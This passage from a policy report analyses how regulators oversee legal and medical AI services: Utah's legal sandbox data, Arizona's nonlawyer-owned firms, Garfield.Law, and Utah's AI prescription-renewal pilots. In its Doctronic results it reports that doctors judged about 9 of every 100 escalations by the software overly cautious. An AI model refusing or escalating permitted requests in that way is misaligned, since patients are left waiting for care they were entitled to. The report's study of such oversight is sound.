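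Money was another reason to be selective. The Innovation Office cost about $384,000 a year. Temporary grants covered most of that, and the court expected new fees to raise only about $25,000 in the first year. The court moved the office's administration to the state bar but kept the final say over who could take part. That safeguard matters because many of the bar's members compete with the businesses in the sandbox.

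In September 2024 the court went further, after finding that many providers had little connection to Utah. Some had apparently used their authorisation to suggest that the court endorsed them, or to enter restricted advertising markets. Many alternative business structures seemed to think that authorisation let lawyers without Utah licences serve clients. Low-innovation providers were also taking a disproportionate share of the office's time. The providers rated least risky were therefore causing much of the regulator's trouble, contrary to what their risk levels suggested, though the court was describing misuse and wasted effort rather than bad legal advice.

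The court therefore required all providers, including those already in the sandbox, to reach underserved people in Utah. It expected the number of providers to fall sharply, because three-quarters of them were low-innovation businesses that differed from ordinary law firms only in their ownership. The court also stopped accepting for-profit companies that mainly offered immigration services, which it thought posed an outsized risk and offered little useful innovation. It told the office to resume processing applications.

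A February 2025 fee change may work against these aims. The court replaced an annual fee of $250 plus 0.5% of sandbox revenue with a flat $5,000. A provider with sandbox revenue of $100,000 would previously have paid $750. Any provider with less than $950,000 in sandbox revenue now pays more, so the change is hardest on small services for people who cannot afford much.

The pilot was meant to last two years, but the court extended it to seven, and it is due to end in August 2027. The court may allow providers in good standing to continue after that.

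### What Utah's committee says about AI

In 2025 the court set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform to recommend what should replace the sandbox. The committee's working group on AI and legal technology concluded in an August 2026 draft report that the sandbox had been "ahead of its time". When the sandbox opened, no commercially significant generative language model was available to the public. By the time AI systems could handle complex legal tasks, people were using them directly, and the companies behind them had not asked Utah for permission.

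Three software-based services joined at the moderate level: 1Law, Superlegal and Rasa Legal. The court authorised 1Law in September 2020 (Utah Supreme Court, *Sandbox Authorization Packet*, 2020). Rasa Legal, which helps people clear criminal records, has since left the sandbox. According to the draft, the court authorised one high-innovation provider, which withdrew without opening. Earlier accounts, including IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, say that the court approved none. Either way, Utah has no record of how software performs when no lawyer checks it, which is what a regulator would most want to know about chatbots.

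The working group blames the design of the sandbox as well as its timing. Vetting and audits took a lot of work, the office had only about two full-time staff, and it did not bring in technology experts. Frequent rule changes also deterred investors. For other states considering a sandbox, the group recommends more staff, access to technical expertise and a good data system from the start.

For Utah, the group proposes dropping individual approval of legal technology. Its draft rule would exempt software, including AI, from the ban on unauthorized practice if users see conspicuous notices that:

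- the tool is not a lawyer and does not provide the same advice or service as one
- attorney-client privilege does not apply, so what users type is not confidential and could become evidence in court
- the tool can make mistakes and is no substitute for a licensed professional's advice

Under this draft rule, the debt chatbot could launch without an assessment, an audit or any reporting. Its owners would only have to warn users that their information was not confidential, whereas the sandbox would require them to keep it confidential. The group considered requiring a lawyer's involvement, as Colorado does, and left the question open for discussion.

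The draft describes Texas's AI exemption as recent, but it dates from 1999. Its long survival shows that a disclosure rule can be workable, but not that a notice protects users.

In February, an interim report in the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026) papers warned against relying only on complaints and lawsuits to protect consumers. The August draft preserves users' right to sue, but concedes that many people without lawyers could not afford to. The group makes a good case that two employees cannot vet every legal chatbot, but regulators could still do some checking. They could, for instance, require companies to keep records and then audit a random sample of them, which would cost less than approving every product in advance.

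The working group was due to discuss the draft on 2 September 2026. It wants a period of public comment before the court changes the rule.

### Newer pilots

Washington's supreme court approved a similar pilot in December 2024, open to companies and nonprofits that lawyers do not own. According to LawNext's *Seeking to Expand Access to Justice, Washington State Pilot Will Allow Non-Lawyer* (2024), the pilot will run for ten years from when the first provider gets approval. The Washington State Bar Association was accepting applications by January 2026.

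Washington's sandbox differs mainly in requiring each applicant to propose an experiment. The state Supreme Court's *Order 25700-B-721* requires a specific hypothesis about how changing a rule would affect access to legal services, and a study to test it. The company with the debt chatbot might predict that more people would respond to lawsuits if software could advise them, and then compare its users with similar people who did not have the chatbot.

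This could provide the kind of evidence missing in Utah, where the court admitted in 2023 that it had "very little data" on whether its reforms were benefiting consumers. But a company that designs a study of its own product has an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, so the reliability of the results will depend on how strictly Washington reviews the study plans. A small charity may also find a study harder to run than the service itself.

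Minnesota has loosened its rules for individuals rather than companies. Its legal paraprofessionals can advise tenants in housing disputes and appear in court for them, but a supervising lawyer must sign their court papers. Tenants may find cheaper help as a result, but a software company cannot get a chatbot approved under the scheme.

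## What do the outcome data from Utah and Arizona show?

By January 2024, providers in Utah's sandbox had delivered 76,216 legal services, and the Innovation Office had received 14 client complaints. Nine involved one of the three harms the office watches for, such as a wrong legal result. These figures come from Cornett and colleagues' November 2025 evaluation for IAALS, the fullest public account of the services' outcomes. They are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, and they provide almost no information about software that advises people without a lawyer.

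### How the evaluators got their figures

The evaluators copied figures by hand from 38 monthly Innovation Office reports, which relied on data from the providers. They also surveyed providers, interviewed six people who had helped develop or run the sandbox, and studied court orders, manuals and the office's website. They did not follow clients through their cases or check any legal work. They describe the data on quality as "extremely limited", because the only usable evidence was complaints and a few audits.

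Of the 90 organisations surveyed in July 2023, 35 replied, and only four of those had withdrawn or failed to get in. Respondents listed their own goals and said they had met 76% of them at least as well as expected. One provider's goal was to "begin a successful marketing strategy", so a provider could score well without its clients being better off.

The mix of services also limits what the figures can show. End-of-life planning, such as writing wills, was the most common service for most of the first year and a half. Business, immigration and military matters later became the most common. Housing never ranked higher than fifth in the monthly reports and disappeared from the rankings after August 2022, so the data probably include few tenants facing eviction.

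### Checking the arithmetic

Several of the published figures do not match the counts behind them.

| Published figure | What the counts give |
|---|---|
| One complaint per 4,011 services | 76,216 ÷ 14 = one per 5,444 |
| One harm-related complaint per 8,468 services | 76,216 ÷ 9 = one per 8,468 |
| Complaints about less than 0.01% of services | 14 complaints are 0.018%, and the nine harm-related ones are 0.012% |
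| 60,284 services by lawyers and 13,932 by nonlawyers | These add up to 74,216, which is 2,000 short |

The first figure would be right if there had been 19 complaints. Cornett and colleagues took it from the Innovation Office's January 2024 report, so the mistake may have started there. The nonlawyer count is probably a misprint for 15,932. That number would bring the counts to the stated total, and it matches the 21% share given elsewhere in the evaluation. The July 2023 figures are also inconsistent, since the low- and moderate-innovation services add up to 63,572 but the stated total is 60,798.

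These errors are small, and complaints were rare by any count. But the claim of "fewer than 0.01%" also appears in IAALS's summary for the public, which concludes that the sandbox is delivering services "safely at scale". Readers cannot easily check the claim because the office took the monthly reports off its website in early 2025.

Nine complaints are also too few to give a precise rate. Allowing for chance alone, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 18,500.

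### What a complaint rate measures

These figures include a harmed client only if she realises that something went wrong, knows where to complain and decides to do so. If, hypothetically, one harmed client in 20 complained, the rate of 1 in 8,468 would mean that about 1 in 423 services caused harm, or 180 services instead of nine. The evaluation does not estimate what share of harmed clients actually complain. Some complaints may also be unfounded, which would make the true rate of harm lower.

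People are especially unlikely to complain about some of the services that the sandbox delivered most. A mistake in a will may not be discovered until the client has died, and an immigrant whose application goes wrong may not want to contact an official body. Immigration was the second most common service by the second half of 2023, and the court restricted it in 2024 despite the low complaint rate.

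Growth also makes a programme look safer than it is, because a service counts as soon as the provider reports it, while a complaint about it may not arrive for months or years. In the sandbox's early days, there was one harm-related complaint for every 1,500 services, according to IAALS. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) reports one for every 3,892 by June 2022, and by January 2024 the figure was one for every 8,468. Providers may have improved, but the number of services also tripled between July 2022 and January 2024, so many were too recent for problems to have emerged.

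The complaint rate also depends on whether it is measured per service or per client. By July 2023 about 24,000 clients had received 60,798 services, or roughly two and a half each. If that ratio held until January 2024, there was one harm-related complaint for about every 3,300 clients. If one harmed client in 20 complained, about 1 client in 167 would have been harmed. A provider could also lower its complaint rate per service by reporting one eviction case as three services: reading the notice, drafting the answer and preparing for the hearing. Counting clients or cases would prevent this.

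### Three audits and no comparison group

Audits can find mistakes that clients miss. The office carried out three during the study period, all of moderate-innovation providers. The reviewers found no "material or substantial harm" and judged the services at least satisfactory. If each audit covered the standard 20 files, they saw 60 files, out of 43,900 services at that level. If those files were chosen at random and none contained a serious error, a serious error rate above 5% would be unlikely. But even if 2% of services contained a serious error, a random sample of 60 files would include none of them about 30% of the time.

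The data also can't show whether the sandbox did better or worse than ordinary lawyers. Cornett and colleagues note that nobody systematically tracks equivalent data for traditional legal services. Pioneer Institute's *A Better Way to Regulate* nevertheless calls a 2022 Utah rate of one complaint per 2,123 services "on par or better than traditional lawyers", without a figure for lawyers to support the comparison. Counting complaints to a state bar wouldn't provide a comparable rate, because a bar does not know how many services its members delivered.

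The study of solicitors and nonlawyer agencies in England and Wales used a better method because it tested both groups' work directly. Utah could do something similar by having lawyers review a mix of files from the sandbox and ordinary law firms without knowing which were which.

### Why the data do not cover chatbots working alone

The evaluation's most important finding for AI is that no high-innovation provider delivered a service. These providers work with little or no ongoing involvement by a lawyer. The court authorised only one, and it withdrew before launching.

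Lawyers were involved in everything else as well. The office sorted services into two categories:

- **Lawyer:** a lawyer, a lawyer's employee, or software that completed documents with a lawyer's involvement.
- **Nonlawyer:** a person without a law licence, or software, in either case with a lawyer's involvement.

No category covered software acting alone. Both categories include software, so the totals do not show how many services it delivered. IAALS published an early figure of more than 550 services delivered by software, when clients had sought about 3,000 services in all, but lawyers were also involved in the services that software delivered.

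Even moderate-innovation providers relied heavily on lawyers, their employees or document software. These must have accounted for at least 28,000 of the providers' 43,900 services, or nearly two-thirds, because nonlawyers delivered only about 15,900 services in the whole sandbox, using the corrected count. The monthly figures also don't link complaints to types of provider, so the rate of harm-related complaints for nonlawyers could be anywhere from zero, if none of the nine concerned them, to about 1 in 1,770 services, if all did.

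A developer therefore cannot cite these figures as evidence that a chatbot is safe to use without a lawyer. Suppose a chatbot in a supervised service drafts answers that give 100 tenants the wrong deadline, and a lawyer corrects 95 of them before the tenants see them. The complaint rate would reflect only the five that got through. Without the lawyer, all 100 tenants would get the wrong date. The sandbox did not record how often lawyers corrected the software, which would have been one of the most useful things to know.

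Software can also repeat the same mistake across many users. A careless paralegal might miscalculate a few deadlines, but a chatbot that miscounts weekends under a county's rules might give the wrong date to everyone there who asks. A programme could go for years with very few complaints and then have hundreds from one faulty update. Small audits and long-run averages are poor ways to detect that kind of risk.

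The technology has also changed. Providers had delivered 37,764 of the services, about half, by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. The data do support the narrower conclusion that lawyers can work with nonlawyers and software in new kinds of business without prompting many complaints.

### Was the sandbox worth its cost?

In May 2026 Cornett and colleagues published a social return on investment analysis, which puts a dollar value on a programme's benefits and divides it by the cost. They estimated that the sandbox produced between $1.17 and $1.71 in social value for every dollar invested from August 2020 to July 2023.

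| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Running the Innovation Office | $1,121,280 | $1,121,280 |
| Time of justices, court staff and volunteers | $148,497 | $412,633 |
| **Total cost** | **$1,269,777** | **$1,533,913** |
| Clients' savings on lawyers' fees | $963,072 | $1,191,680 |
| Clients' savings on missed work, childcare and similar costs | $317,952 | $742,348 |
| Court time | $204,002 | $681,733 |
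| **Total benefit** | **$1,485,026** | **$2,615,761** |
| **Benefit per dollar** | **$1.17** | **$1.71** |

The largest benefit is the saving on lawyers' fees. A national survey found that people took their most serious legal problem to a lawyer about 23% of the time. The evaluators lowered this to 18% to 20%, because people are less likely to hire a lawyer for minor problems. They assumed that each sandbox service replaced one hour of a lawyer's time. Utah lawyers charged an average of $250 to $260 an hour and a sandbox service cost $162 on average, so a client who would have hired a lawyer saved $88 to $98.

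The savings estimate assumes that a typical service replaces one hour of a lawyer's time. If it replaced two hours, the savings would be nearly four times as large. If it replaced less than about 40 minutes, there would be no savings. The evaluators consider one hour cautious, and for a will or a set of company papers it probably is. But the average client bought two or three services, some of which may have been small pieces of one job.

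The evaluators assumed that the people who bought the remaining four-fifths of services would otherwise have handled the problem without a lawyer. At the average price, those services cost about $8 million. The analysis leaves out that spending and most of the help's value to the buyers.

The evaluators assumed that affected clients each saved 0.05% to 0.10% of Utah's median household income, or $46 to $92, on missed work, childcare and similar costs. They acknowledge that there is little research on how large these costs usually are.

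The figure for court time is harder to justify as a benefit. Judges and clerks spend extra time on people without lawyers, so sandbox services might free some of that time. The evaluators estimated that these services might have affected 1.7% to 2.9% of civil and family cases, then calculated the share of court salaries spent on that many cases. They state that this is not an estimate of money saved, but they include the full amount in the ratio, as if those cases would have taken no court time. The return falls to between $1.01 and $1.26 without this amount, and to about 77 cents if household costs are also excluded.

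The range is also narrower than the estimates justify, because it pairs the low benefit with the low cost and the high benefit with the high cost. Pairing the low benefit with the high cost gives a return of 97 cents, and the opposite pairing gives $2.06, so the evaluators' numbers are consistent with a programme that breaks even.

Finally, the analysis leaves out the value of homes saved by good advice or lost through bad advice. These could easily outweigh a saving of $88 on a lawyer's fee, so even a modest number of prevented or wrongful evictions could change whether the sandbox looks worthwhile. The analysis is a reasonable first attempt at a hard calculation, but it can't settle whether the sandbox did more good than harm.

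### Stanford's study of both states

Stanford researchers Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca (2025) compared Utah with Arizona, which opened its legal market in a different way. *Legal Innovation After Reform* concludes that "consumer harm remains minimal" in both states. According to LawNext, the researchers counted 20 complaints in Utah up to April 2025 and a harm-to-service ratio of about 1 in 5,869. That ratio is normally the number of harm-related complaints divided by the number of legal services delivered.

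The figure of 1 in 5,869 could be better or worse than the earlier 1 in 8,468, depending on which complaints it counts. It may count all 20, which would mean that Utah's providers had delivered about 117,000 services and that complaints overall had become slightly rarer. If it counts only the harm-related complaints, those had become more common. It cannot be based on just the nine from January 2024, because nine times 5,869 is fewer services than the sandbox had delivered by then.

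The Stanford and IAALS studies do not independently confirm each other on Utah, since both depend on complaints that reached the same office. Their authors also have ties to the programme. IAALS published the proposal on which Utah based its sandbox, and Lucy Ricca, who co-wrote that proposal and the Stanford study, was the first director of the Innovation Office. Few people know the programme better, and their involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is another reason for a study that checks the legal work itself.

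Between 2022 and April 2025, the number of authorised providers in Utah fell from 39 to 11, while Arizona's rose from 19 to 136. Neither change is much evidence about safety. Utah's number fell mainly because the court restricted the sandbox to services for underserved people in Utah, and Arizona's rose because Arizona had no such limit.

### How Arizona's licence works

In most states only lawyers may own a law firm or share in its fees. Arizona's supreme court repealed that rule in 2020 after deciding it was an economic restriction, not an ethical one, according to Stanford Law School. A firm with nonlawyer owners now needs a licence as an alternative business structure (ABS). Its owners must be "fit and proper", according to DarrowEverett's *Rewiring Rule 5.4*. A committee reviews each application and advises the supreme court, which decides.

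Nonlawyers may then own and control the firm, but only licensed lawyers may practise law in it, as Bloomberg Law's *Letting Private Equity Buy Law Firms May Stifle Service, Mobility* explains. An investor could buy an Arizona firm that defends tenants, pay for advertising and build software to organise the cases, but a lawyer would still have to be responsible for advising the tenants. In Utah, the investor could also ask permission for trained nonlawyers or software to give the advice.

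The Arizona programme therefore tests a different worry, that owners who are not lawyers will put profit ahead of clients. The same worry counted against the traffic-ticket company TIKD in Florida. The programme is relevant to AI services that employ lawyers, since outside investors will own many of them, but even a perfect record in Arizona would not show that software can safely give legal advice.

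Arizona regulates these firms like any other law firm and does not limit the kinds of cases they take. Many of them handle personal injury claims and mass torts, in which large numbers of people sue over the same product or event. Advertising can bring in many such clients at once, which probably helps explain why these firms appeal to investors. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Law Firm Severs Back Office for $125 Million Investment* reports that a company linked to Fortress Investment Group owns 20% of one personal injury firm. The Stanford researchers had already named private equity ownership and the concentration in personal injury work as concerns. The only nonprofit providers in either state that focus on people with low incomes are in Utah's sandbox.

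### What the *Arizona Republic* found

In early 2026 the *Arizona Republic* published an investigation by the journalist Laura Gersony that gave a much less favourable picture. She interviewed clients, read court records and looked at how individual firms operated. LawNext summarises her findings:

- More than a dozen licensed firms faced accusations of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws.
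- At least half of the licensed firms did business in other states, and only a tenth specifically emphasised Arizona in their marketing.
- Some worked like call centres, signing up clients and passing the cases to lawyers elsewhere.
- Several members of the committee that advises the court on licences also earned money by counselling applicants.
- Only two firms had received discipline, which was mild, and a third might lose its licence.

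Alabama prosecutors were looking into one firm's connection to what they called a deceptive scheme involving car accident victims. A woman in Texas accused another firm of illegal robocalls and later settled with it. A third firm urged authors to leave a class action settlement, and a federal judge in California accused it of misleading them to make a "quick buck".

The Republic's list and the complaint rate aren't comparable, because the list counts firms and the rate is based on individual services. More than a dozen firms, close to a tenth of all licensees, are on the list because they have faced an accusation of any kind. That proportion looks far more worrying than one complaint in thousands of services, but a large firm could treat nearly all its clients well and still be on the list.

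Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, told LawNext that allegations of harm deserve to be taken seriously, but that she had yet to see any data on whether ABS firms harm clients at a higher rate than other law firms. She is right that the investigation doesn't show a higher rate. Firms owned only by lawyers also advertise aggressively for injured clients, and some of them break the rules. But without comparative data, it is just as hard to show that ABS firms are as safe as others.

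By her account, the researchers measured harm in Arizona by counting published disciplinary orders against the firms and the lawyers responsible for their compliance, which helps explain why they found so little. An order appears only after someone has complained and a regulator has investigated and acted. Clients in Alabama or Texas may also turn to their own state's courts or prosecutors, and those cases would not appear in Arizona's disciplinary records. Ann Timmer, Arizona's chief justice, told the newspaper that the court lacked the capacity to monitor licensees "all the time". A short list of disciplinary orders is therefore weak evidence that clients are safe.

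The investigation has the opposite weakness, because a reporter looking for problems will naturally find the worst firms, and the accusations it reports are not findings of wrongdoing. But it does show that the official figures missed serious complaints. That could be a useful lesson for anyone running a programme for AI services, because an app licensed in one state can reach people in all the others.

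### Changes since the investigation

Timmer defended the programme but said she was uncomfortable with how some firms used their licences. On 10 February 2026 court regulators backed tighter rules. Under the text that Arizona Courts published for comment, a licence must benefit people or organisations in Arizona, and every ABS must provide legal services to consumers. The second condition is aimed at firms that only find clients for others.

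Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Bar Wants Tighter Restrictions on Investor-Fueled Firms* (2026) reports that the State Bar of Arizona said the proposal did not go far enough, because applicants would not have to prove how their licence would benefit Arizona. A lawyer on the licensing committee, writing in a personal capacity, defended the proposal against the bar in an *ACJA Forum Comment* (2026). Bloomberg Law has since reported that the court system's policymaking body updated its rules to crack down on firms that generate leads for lawyers in other states.

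These changes deal with where firms work and what they do, but the proposals did not require firms to report complaints or results, which Utah's providers must do. Without such reports, the next study of Arizona will again have to rely on disciplinary orders.

Other states have become more wary of nonlawyer ownership. Illinois has banned its lawyers from sharing fees with out-of-state ABS firms, according to Law360's *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry*. On 2 October 2026, the Tennessee Supreme Court kept its ban on nonlawyer ownership but left room to reconsider it, according to Akers's *Tennessee Supreme Court denies private equity ownership of law firms*.

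## What conditions apply when a regulator approves an AI service directly?

Utah's legal sandbox never tested software that worked without a lawyer, but regulators have approved two AI services that do much of a professional's work. Garfield AI recovers debts in England and Wales, and Doctronic renews prescriptions in Utah. Both approvals set conditions on what the software may do and when a person must step in.

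### Garfield, a law firm for small debts

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law Ltd, its first purely AI-based law firm. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded the firm with a quantum physicist. The firm helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) reports that Garfield acts only for claimants, charges £2 a letter, and can draft claim forms, settlement letters and replies to incoming documents.

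If a café owed a baker £3,000, Garfield would draft a letter demanding payment. If the café ignored the letter, Garfield would draft a claim form and guide the baker through the process up to trial. An ordinary chatbot may also advise the baker, because England lets anyone give legal advice. But conducting the case for her is a reserved activity, which requires authorisation.

The SRA's approval rests on four main safeguards:

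- Garfield takes a step only if the client approves it.
- It cannot propose case law, where language models are especially likely to make things up.
- Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work.
- The firm must have insurance, as other solicitors' firms do.

The ban on case law prevents mistakes like the citation of a nonexistent case, *Carr v. Gateway*, in one of Graciela Dela Torre's filings. The baker loses little from the ban, since most small debt claims depend on what the parties agreed and who has paid. A tenant whose defence depended on how courts had read a statute would lose more. The service could still make other legal mistakes, such as giving a wrong deadline.

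Client approval is a limited safeguard because the client may not recognize legal errors. The baker can see that a letter gives the wrong amount, but she probably can't tell whether it claims the right rate of interest. Dela Torre also approved ChatGPT's motions, in the sense that she chose to file them. Approval keeps the client in control of her case, but someone else has to check the law.

*Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (Law Society of Ireland, 2025) reports that Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, welcomed Garfield's approval but stressed that solicitors are still accountable. If Garfield sends out a hundred defective claims, its clients can complain to a regulator and the firm is insured, whereas a business that drafts the same claims with a general chatbot has neither protection.

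These safeguards mainly protect Garfield's clients. The people they sue may face more claims, because a £2 letter makes small debts cheaper to pursue, and Garfield does not act for defendants. There is also little public evidence of how well the system works. News of a court win came out in June 2026, but one win doesn't show how often its drafts contain mistakes.

### Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements

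Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, separately from the supreme court's legal sandbox. The office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that temporarily relaxes state rules for one AI product on stated conditions. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign. The first term lasts up to 12 months, but the office can end an agreement at any time, for any reason.

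One early agreement covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* describes a phased rollout in participating school districts. The app guides users through conversations, encourages healthy coping, and is supposed to recognise when a human needs to step in.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah announced its agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in January 2026. The terms appear in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties had signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. A patient whose blood pressure tablets are running out would go through these steps:

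1. She creates an account and proves her identity through an outside service.
2. She uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the name matches and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software searches Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription.
4. It asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
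5. It applies clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, it approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

The software may not start a new prescription or change a dose. Patients must see a clinician, in person or by video, after a limited number of renewals.

The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, from vitamin E to blood thinners. It excluded controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. The state has since removed butalbital, a sedative that can be habit-forming, and flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Their removal suggests that excluding controlled substances was not enough to make the list low risk.

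If Doctronic's software cannot confirm a patient's identity or read her label, it declines to help and gives her an email address for technical support. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the software sends the case to a doctor. The first rule protects against fraud, but a patient about to run out of a blood thinner needs more help than a technical support address provides.

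The agreement also requires escalation when a case is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions under a later agreement, has more specific triggers. The Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, pregnancy and a patient's request. An auditor can check whether Legion's software handed over every pregnant patient much more easily than whether Doctronic's handed over every "complex" case, because Doctronic's own thresholds determine what counts as complex.

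### How the software earns more autonomy

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, the software can send renewals itself, and doctors review every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Like the legal sandbox's audits, the first of these checks could easily miss rare mistakes. If the software wrongly renewed 0.2% of prescriptions, 250 randomly chosen cases would include no such mistake about 61% of the time. The first 250 patients also had to cover the whole drug list, an average of little more than one patient per drug. Doctors could finish the first phase having reviewed hundreds of renewals for blood pressure tablets and hardly any for blood thinners.

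The state later fixed much of this problem. Each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions and get the office's approval before it can move to the second phase. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will check 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

The agreement requires doctors to review every case in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check a sample of 10%. The discrepancy matters because this phase is the first in which patients receive drugs that no doctor has approved in advance.

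### The first results

Doctronic must report every month how many requests its software accepts and denies, how often doctors agree with its decisions, and any complaints or harm to patients it learns of. Utah's legal sandbox collected no comparable figures on how often lawyers corrected software.

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare gives them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

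| Software's decision | Requests | Doctors' view |
|---|---|---|
| **Renew** | 72 | The first doctor agreed in about 66 cases and wanted more information in about 6 |
| **Do not renew, and escalate** | 28 | Doctors agreed in about 19 cases and found about 9 overly cautious |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. After that, 97% of the software's recommended renewals had approval from at least one doctor, up from 91% after the first review. The second review could only raise the figure, because one approval was enough and no one rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved. Sending some of those to a second doctor would have shown whether the first was missing mistakes.

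Legion must reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's rate is below both thresholds, even after the second review. The two companies handle different drugs and may count agreement differently, so their rates may not be directly comparable. Doctronic's original agreement with its regulator named the measures but didn't set a pass mark. A pass mark makes it harder for a company and its regulator to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough.

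The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Cases where doctors and the software disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

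Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. That could spare patients unnecessary waits, but it might also approve some renewals that a doctor should have stopped. The earlier agreement rate would no longer describe the changed software, yet the regulatory agreement does not require the review of 250 cases to start again after such a change.

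### Who answers for a bad renewal?

A Doctronic doctor's name goes on every prescription, including those that the software will eventually approve alone. Under the agreement Doctronic signed, the state's licensing division will not take action against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor relied on the software and did not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. That is hard to reconcile with the statement in the state's FAQ that the licensing standards for doctors in these pilots remain "untouched".

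That promise has a practical reason, since few doctors would put their names to prescriptions they had never seen if they could lose their licences for it. But the promise means that the named doctor has less to fear from the licensing division than a doctor who renews a prescription without reading the file. The SRA announced no such exemption for Garfield's solicitors.

Patients can still sue, because the agreement preserves their legal remedies and the state bars companies in its programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. An interviewee told Drug Topics (2026) that Doctronic had acknowledged that it and its doctors were liable for problems the software caused. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor who sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled how to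 divide the blame, mostly because they have not been asked to decide it.

The original agreement does not mention insurance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now states that companies must either carry malpractice cover that includes AI or insure themselves, and Doctronic says it has such a policy. Self-insurance is much weaker protection when the company is a start-up, because it may have no money left to pay an injured patient.

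### What the doctors objected to

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that every refill needs a new clinical decision, because otherwise patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, had made a similar objection in Fortune (2026), saying that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability".

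The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This answered the immediate safety concern but not the board's main one, which was what would happen when doctors stopped approving renewals. The complaint about consultation also had merit, since Doctronic's own proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

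Whether the software is safe enough depends partly on what a refill normally involves. The board described a careful reassessment, but Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, eight sets of questions from software may be more thorough than what many patients get now. Utah's legal sandbox likewise compares services with the help people already get.

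But a doctor's office often has the patient's records, which may show problems the patient doesn't know about. Someone whose kidneys are failing may feel well and truthfully tell Doctronic that nothing has changed. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should depend on access to patients' electronic health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for a discussion with the board, lists "improved" requirements for records among the changes to the pilot.

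Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore depends partly on the agency not intervening, and the agency's plans could change.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

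Mello thought most of the drugs on Doctronic's list were low risk but warned about "scope creep", in which approval for one use of AI soon leads to much wider use. In April, Utah officials reassured the medical board that Doctronic could not start new prescriptions. In September, the state's pilot with another company, Nolla Health, began letting AI start new prescriptions for acne.

Utah's pilot lets Nolla's software issue initial prescriptions under set conditions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The software may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, only to adults, and not for severe acne. It must choose from treatments approved in advance. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes alone and a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily. After that,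 doctors review a weekly sample.

Utah requires fewer advance checks for new acne prescriptions than for renewals. This makes some sense, because a poor choice of acne cream usually does less harm than the wrong dose of a blood thinner. The harm a mistake could do seems a better guide to how much review a prescription needs than whether it is new.

### Could Utah approve a legal service this way?

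Utah's AI office accepts applications from any regulated field, but the pilots it has named so far are all in health care. The obstacle for legal services was getting the required second signature, because the supreme court regulates lawyers, not the state agencies that can sign for doctors and dentists.

A 2026 amendment, HB 320, lets the courts join these agreements, according to the Better Utah Institute. A company with a chatbot for tenants could therefore apply to the AI office and ask the supreme court to join the agreement. The court doesn't have to join, and it can waive its own rules without the amendment, as it has done through its sandbox since 2020.

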